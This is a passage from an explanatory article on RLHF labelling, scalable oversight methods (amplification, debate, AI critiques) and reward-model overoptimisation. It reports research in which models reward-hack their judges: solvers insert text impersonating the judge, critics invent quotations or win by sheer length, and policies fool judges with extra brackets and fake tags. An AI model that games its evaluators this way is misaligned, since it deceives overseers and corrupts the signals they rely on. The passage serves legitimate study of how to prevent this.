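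This is consistent with the tenfold saving from exploration at Google DeepMind. That saving was measured against offline training, so it includes the benefit of collecting choices on the current policy's answers. Oh and colleagues' random baseline already had that benefit. They also tested only one selection rule, which used the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate ensemble.

Active selection did help when training was unstable. In one experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Results varied widely across the runs with random selection because some collapsed. Even in this experiment, active selection did not meaningfully improve the win rate.

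How many labels selection can save depends on how much the candidate pairs differ in informativeness. If the model can learn from only a tenth of the available pairs, a perfect selection rule could avoid 90% of the labels, but if it can learn from four-fifths of them, the rule could avoid at most 20%. A real rule will avoid fewer. Pairs newly generated by a good policy may all be fairly informative, which is how Oh and colleagues explain their result.

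Whether careful selection is worthwhile also depends on the price of a label. Labelling more examples at random is usually cheaper when a judge model supplies labels for a fraction of a cent. When an expert needs nearly two hours for each judgement, even a slow selection method adds little to the cost, so it can save money by reducing the number of labels only modestly.

A developer can start by labelling a random batch, then split the next one between random and active selection and compare the results. The random labels are worth keeping whichever method does better, because estimating final quality from a few labels is much simpler when they are a fair sample.

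## Getting judgements on work that raters cannot assess unaided

Choosing comparisons carefully saves money only if the raters' answers are useful. Some work is too long, too technical or too easily made to look right for a person to judge reliably, and spending more on ratings then only produces more wrong judgements.

Suppose an AI agent submits a 5,000-line change to a payment system. The code passes every test but has a security hole that appears only when two distant functions run together. If a reviewer would find the hole in three days, judging the code is merely expensive, but if good reviewers would approve it however long they had, the task is beyond their competence. A research plan can be even harder to judge, because there are no tests to run and the results may take years.

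Extra raters can make this problem worse. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing the hole, a majority of three will notice it only 2.8% of the time.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that raters at OpenAI were already missing flaws. Contractors reviewed short programs in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet language models caught more of the bugs. The paper also examined ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. A second rater working alone marked down 6% of them, while raters who saw a model's critique marked down 24%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers where the model claimed to have found a problem.

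### Splitting the question into parts

One way to extend human judgement is to divide a hard question into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed doing this repeatedly, with help from the model in training. They call the method iterated amplification:

1. A person breaks the question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
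3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to predict that final answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now handle harder subquestions.

Their example compares two designs for a public transit system. Learning from real outcomes would mean waiting about ten years for each new data point. Instead, a person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to one about construction, which leads to a search for similar projects. The person still has to decide how to weigh cost against usefulness, and the model learns those value judgements along with the facts.

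The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even a small advantage, such as ten copies working together doing 10% better than one, gives the model something to learn from.

Mistakes can accumulate, however. Suppose an answer is right only if all five of its subanswers are right. If 98% of subanswers are correct, about 90% of final answers will be. If each subquestion is split into five again, the final answer depends on 25 parts and is right only about 60% of the time, unless the person notices that some parts don't fit together.

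In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model learned five puzzle-like tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up a real research plan.

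The main objection to splitting up the work is that some flaws aren't in any single part. In the payment system, each of the two functions may look fine because it leaves a security check to the other. A person can ask a subquestion about how the functions interact, and the trained model doesn't have to split up its own work, since splitting is only used to produce its training data. But this helps only if someone thinks to ask about the interaction.

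### Debate before a judge

Debate gives the job of finding the right subquestion to an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game:

1. Two models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
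4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both models train on many such games.

Suppose a model claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them, but the opponent can ask for a separate total for each half of the range. At least one of these totals must be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong one and asks for it to be split in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the models disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that.

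Irving and colleagues' central premise is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth. They first tested this with a weak image classifier as the judge, which was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport their colour, whereas a language model can invent evidence.

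The most serious theoretical objection is that a dishonest model can hide a false step where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Suppose a model claims that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. It divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. A quick test can show the opponent that the number is not prime, but finding a range that contains a divisor would require factoring the number, which may be infeasible for both models.

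The proposed remedy lets the opponent give probabilities instead of pointing to the error. The opponent might give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true, which leaves only a 37% chance that all of them are true. To win, the first model has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the false step is either. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how stable the argument is, so it does not cover every question.

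Another worry was that the honest model might need exponentially more computation as questions get longer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest model can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest model that uses exponentially many.

### Can people judge debates?

These results assume that the judge decides the last step correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants in each group started with a false general belief about their topic. In the main test, about 90 people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.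 Language models also judged debates, and the table shows three of them, tested without beliefs implanted by the researchers.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is unlikely to be chance. Other participants questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, and their accuracy did not improve. Still, 57.6% in a group this size is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's choices, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

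Style also influences judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's view. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The experiment included only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one language model, so ordinary debates may be less misleading, although training that rewards winning would tend to produce such tricks.

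### Critiques that help raters find flaws

Assisted critique is simpler than debate. A model points out possible flaws, and a person decides which are real. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained, pointed out that any other folder whose name began with "safedir" would also pass the check. A reviewer might never think of this but can confirm it in a minute.

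They trained and used CriticGPT as follows:

1. Contractors hide bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one.
2. A model writes several critiques of each altered program.
3. The contractors rank the critiques, which is easier because they know where the bugs are.
4. A reward model learns these rankings, and CriticGPT trains to score highly on it.
5. Other contractors review programs with CriticGPT's comments in front of them, deleting the wrong ones and adding what it missed.

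Contractors wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT than without it, and their reviews included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. However, the programs were short, and the experiment did not test whether a model trained on the assisted reviews would write better code. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when given a model's critiques.

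Giving raters a model-written critique assumes that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. That assumption fails when the model invents a plausible flaw that the rater can't check, and the method also fails when the model leaves out a real one. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities was smaller in larger models, so a model may detect problems that it never mentions.

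One reply is to reward the critic for exposing flaws, as debate does, and this may not require a long exchange. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge the solutions. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly the whole benefit.

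In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solutions much less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. Before paying for critiques, a developer can use problems with known answers to measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and how often the judge still checks solutions. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

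### Training against a critic

A critique that helps a judge may stop helping once models are trained to win the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker judge model, which stayed fixed, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

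| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. A bigger advantage was that accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell as training continued. Developers without correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained such text by the time training was 30% complete.

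The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at great length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will usually produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable test, because its problems have final answers that settle who was right, while a research plan has none.

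### When assistance misleads raters

People who get help from a model may adopt its mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters marked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people 71.3%.

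The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing search results and quotations without a verdict worked better. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. Showing opposing arguments from the fact-checker, as in a one-round debate, made no significant difference in either case.

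The best system used the fact-checker's verdict when the fact-checker was confident, and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen its evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time. But after raters had practised, their unassisted accuracy rose to 82.7% and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence, then made them less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper found no such imbalance when people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, so splitting a question may protect raters from the model's influence as well as make their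 task easier.

Assistance can be worthwhile even if it sometimes misleads. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the legal requirements for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. They caught most of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations, and the gains from its correct ones outweighed the losses from the wrong ones they accepted. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that more elaborate forms of help had no overall advantage over just consulting the model. Developers should therefore compare any new method with plain consultation as well as with unassisted raters.

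### As models pull ahead of their judges

A judge needs more help as the gap in ability widens, but that help also becomes harder to check. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often a weaker model would successfully oversee one 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger side would win about 91% of ordinary contests. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, but only 10.0% for finding a backdoor in code. Both rates fell further for stronger systems.

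Better assistance can partly make up for a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotations, and a single critique protected the judge much less. When the solver could write a rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with one critique. Rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge, so their value seems to depend on how much help the judge needs.

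Saunders and colleagues found, encouragingly, that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. But people's ability to check the critiques doesn't improve at the same rate, and Carro and colleagues' results with small judge models show that a debate can leave a weak judge worse off.

### Training on easier tasks instead

Developers can also train a model only on tasks that raters can assess, such as code changes of 50 lines, and rely on what it learns carrying over to harder tasks, such as changes of 5,000 lines.

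This assumes that the model learns to do the work well, not merely to satisfy the rater. If reviewers catch every bug in short programs, a model that has learned to write correct code earns the same reward on them as one that has learned to write code reviewers will accept. The two models differ only on long programs, where reviewers miss bugs, so scores on short programs can't distinguish them.

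Skills often transfer to harder versions of the same problem. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on small graph problems got better at larger ones with every training method except plain fine-tuning on example solutions, and GRPO worked best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, performance barely improved or even got worse, though a two-stage training programme did produce substantial transfer. Transfer is therefore more likely when a task looks like a longer version of the training task than when it only needs the same underlying skill.

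Researchers disagree about how much easy examples can teach. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard data, and another in which the hardest examples helped most and easy ones helped very little. Many studies of this question divided tasks only into "easy" and "hard" or used simple problems such as multiplication, which may explain part of the disagreement.

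*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether models trained on more and more checkable tasks will also become good at research tasks that are hard to judge, as some people expect. The paper argues against treating models' skill at writing as support for this expectation, because people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models probably learned it from feedback on similar writing tasks. If so, good writing is no evidence that a model trained on mathematics and code will produce sound research plans.

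Someone therefore still has to judge some of the difficult work to find out whether the skills carried over. A developer could train on short code changes that reviewers can assess alone, then use debate or critiques to judge a small sample of 5,000-line changes.

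## Deciding how hard to optimise a proxy

A developer who has a proxy, such as a reward model, a rubric or the verdicts of model-assisted raters, then has to decide how far to optimise it. Stopping early gives up some of the available improvement, and going too far can leave the system worse than before. KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a developer has optimised the proxy, and it is easiest to calculate for a method that involves no training.

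### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This takes more computation per answer but doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI reports that its web-browsing system WebGPT still did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts let it visit many more websites.

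Best-of-n makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it is a new policy with its own divergence from the original model. To find that divergence, describe each answer by u, the share of the model's answers that the proxy scores lower. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

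KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du.

The last integral equals −1/n, which leaves

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence in nats | Chance of outscoring one random answer on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Beyond small values of n, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers, so best-of-n is practical only for fairly light optimisation.

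Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. If a model can only say "yes" or "no", with equal probability, best-of-64 makes it say the preferred word almost every time. The true divergence is then 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.2. The error is tiny for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.008 nats at n = 64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way.

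### Reusing one pool of answers for every n

A developer using best-of-n also needs to know how the target metric changes as n grows. OpenAI describes a way to estimate this from one pool of judged answers, so the developer doesn't have to run best-of-n many times for each n and pay experts to judge the winners.

Suppose a model writes four answers, and experts give them 3, 4, 9 and 5 points, in order from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The estimate for n = 1 is the average, 5.25. For n = 2, the four answers form six pairs. The 4-point answer has the higher proxy score in one pair, the 9-point answer in two and the 5-point answer in three, so the estimate is (4 + 18 + 15)/6, or about 6.2. The same method gives 6 for n = 3 and 5 for n = 4. These four judgements suggest that raising n helps up to n = 2 and hurts beyond that, though a real pool would need to be much larger.

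With N answers in the pool, the answer ranked i from the bottom gets the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 64 and a pool of 1,000, the top 47 answers carry more than 95% of the weight. Experts who care only about n = 64 could therefore skip most of the pool, but the estimate then rests on few answers and is correspondingly noisy.

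### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues showed how proxies fail when optimised hard. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each proxy, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

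The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the true score improves at first, and β determines how soon it starts to decline. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so developers could optimise against them further. The second formula breaks down very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

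The best stopping point is where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400, and the whole gain is lost at 25 nats, or n of about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. A training run can easily reach such distances because each step moves the policy a little further.

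Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still fitted.

In 2022 OpenAI wrote that in the settings it had studied, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. That figure applies to the reward models of the time, and OpenAI hoped to get much further with better ones. It can't serve as a general limit, because nats aren't comparable across methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, such as a change of spelling, which increases the divergence without changing the proxy score or the true score.

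A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

### Why the true score turns down

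Random error in a proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing answers for their high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the gain that is real is

Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is truly 2 points above average. The proxy overstates the gain, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to proxies failing on answers unlike those in their training data, such as answers much longer than any in it.

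*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why optimising a proxy can first raise the true score and then lower it. Suppose a model can vary only how thoroughly it checks facts, from 0 to 1, and how much it pads its answers, from 0 to 3. The proxy is the sum of the two numbers, and the true score is thoroughness minus half the padding. Starting from zero, the proxy rises fastest when both increase equally, and the true score reaches 0.5 when thoroughness hits its limit. After that, only more padding can raise the proxy, and the true score falls to −0.5 by the time padding reaches 3.

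The proxy's formula stayed the same throughout, and the decline began when the model ran out of one way to raise the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues show that reinforcement learning has this structure in general, with many more dimensions and limits. The policy changes direction each time it reaches a limit, and any change can take it away from the true goal. The risk is smaller when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions.

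A decline in the true score is common but not inevitable. In Karwowski and colleagues' 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3%. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that is always 5 points too high is inaccurate but ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The true score can also stay flat while the proxy rises. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised the pass rate given by a judge model from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge model scored highly, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

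### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but not a clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The smaller of K and ln M is the bottleneck. When K is smaller, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the labels about which answers are good. Once K exceeds ln M, moving further does not help, because the labels contain no more of that information.

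The theorem describes a simplified world with a large collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the answers suitable. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof starts from a policy that ignores rewards, which gains nothing on average. Moving K nats away from it can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

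The limit from the labels follows from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside this set gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best suitable answer among those compared. On average, the best of m draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. About 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt, and the extra 1 in the formula accounts for prompts that none of them suit.

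Aouad and colleagues show that the growth rate is achievable with a scheme that ranks about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. The policy then takes the best from a random group of suitable answers, and the divergence budget sets the group's size. For large M and K, the scheme comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels can lower the gain but don't change the growth rate.

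With p = 1 and no limit on divergence, the ceilings are easy to compute.

| Comparisons | ln(1 + 2M) | Ceiling on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Buying 500 times as many labels raises the ceiling by only 37%. If each comparison takes 3 minutes and labellers earn Prolific's recommended rate, the cost would rise from about $500 to $257,000.

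The middle column also gives the divergence, in nats, beyond which further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. A developer can't use these numbers unchanged, because p depends on how well labels for one prompt carry over to others. If p were 0.001, the figure for 300,000 comparisons would drop from 13.3 nats to 6.4.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. These are the fits for ten versions of the smallest proxy, where an R² of 1 would be perfect.

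| Assumed growth of the peak gain | R² |
|---|---|
| √ln M | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √ln M from ln M, since both curves look almost straight over this range. Without label noise, statistical tests favoured √ln M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Replacing best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning gave nearly the same results.

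The experiments test the shape of the law more than its ceiling of 5.2 standard deviations. Best-of-8,192 uses at most 8.0 nats, which limits the gain to 4.0 standard deviations under the theorem's assumptions, so no proxy could have come near the ceiling. The true rewards were also not quite bell-shaped, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and real policy training for future work.

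The theorem also assumes that the developer picks the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't cover methods that use earlier choices to decide what to ask next, like those tested at Google DeepMind. With 300,000 comparisons, the scheme in the proof ranks about 775 answers, and the best would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the labels had no errors, a knockout tournament, which uses earlier choices to pair winners with winners, would find the best of 300,001 answers with the same number of comparisons. That answer would be about 4.6 standard deviations above average.

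### Penalising distance

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it did no better than stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Whether the penalty helps depends on how easily a policy can fool the proxy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics. The reward came either from rules that checked the final answer and the format, or from a judge model that could see the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

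| Source of the reward and size of the policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty only held the smaller model back. With a judge model, training the larger model without the penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. These results support the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams' recent decision to drop the penalty for rule-based rewards, but they are a strong argument against dropping it when a judge model supplies the reward.

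The last column shows Ackermann and colleagues' own method. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a slight change in the policy greatly lowers the score, while good answers sit on broader peaks. Their method therefore penalises steep gradients instead of distance, so the policy can move any distance as long as the gradients stay small. It adds little to the training time. But it would not help against a flaw that rewards a wide range of bad answers equally. They also did not repeat the runs with the larger model.

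A milder change is to periodically reset the penalty's reference point to the current policy. On summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, measured by a gold reward model. On general instructions, it was no better than an ordinary KL penalty for two of three model sizes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can also fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose the original model writes a certain worthless answer once in 100 million attempts, and the proxy mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A policy that writes this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before gains 100 points on average, yet its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.13 nats. No sensible penalty would prevent that. With light-tailed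 errors, such as those of a bell curve, answers with huge errors are so rare that making them common would require too much divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping requires a way to tell when the target metric has peaked. The most direct way is to measure it at intervals during training. The developer then keeps the version with the best result.

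Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule for when such measurements are unavailable. The developer supplies an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the gain available in its steepest direction. In the padding example, the angle is about 72 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit at first but only 1 once thoroughness reaches its limit, so training stops at exactly the right moment.

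The rule prevented a decline in all their tests, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is designed for the worst case among all rewards within the angle, so if padding had been useful to readers, the rule would have stopped at the same point and lost the benefit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The guarantee does not hold if the true angle is larger than θ.

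Another option is to watch for signs of reward hacking in the policy's answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this with an automatic detector. In that study, stopping training when the detector flagged reward hacking gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

With best-of-n, stopping early means choosing a smaller n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for finding the best n and reports that it clearly beats ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation.

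### Distrusting very high scores

A developer can also keep optimising but discount scores that look unreliable. One way is to train several reward models and compare their scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two methods of combining them from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One uses the lowest score, and the other reduces the combined score when the models disagree. Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 6, 6 and 5, and answer B scores of 9, 8 and 1. B has the higher average, but the first method chooses A because its lowest score is 5 and B's is 1. Choosing A is safer if B's two high scores come from an exploit that doesn't work on the third model.

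Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistakes. If each model's errors have a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the variance only to 0.68, and averaging a thousand only to 0.6. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when the members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that correlations do not fully describe what happens when a policy searches for errors.

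Discounting unfamiliar answers needs only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A poor prediction means the answer is probably unlike any the reward model has learned to score, so the method lowers that answer's score. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but with this correction it kept rising.

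Simply relying less on the top score seems to help less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot control, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The system drew a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the best-scoring one. The improvement was modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

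### Collecting fresh labels

All of these remedies work around a fixed proxy's errors. New comparisons on the current policy's answers can correct them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer splits a training run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the predicted gain is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The extra term, βd ln k, is largest for long runs and for proxies that would otherwise decline quickly. Taken literally, the formula implies that k stages multiply the highest attainable gain by k. As Gao and colleagues note, this must fail beyond some number of stages. They also assume, without having tested it, that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. Fresh labels can't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise or correct the raters' own errors.

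They are also the most expensive remedy. Developers can combine them with the other remedies. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which simulates the loop with a large reward model in place of people, still uses a KL penalty when training the policy.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A copy of the starting model | Can slow learning when the proxy is reliable, and fails if errors are heavy-tailed |
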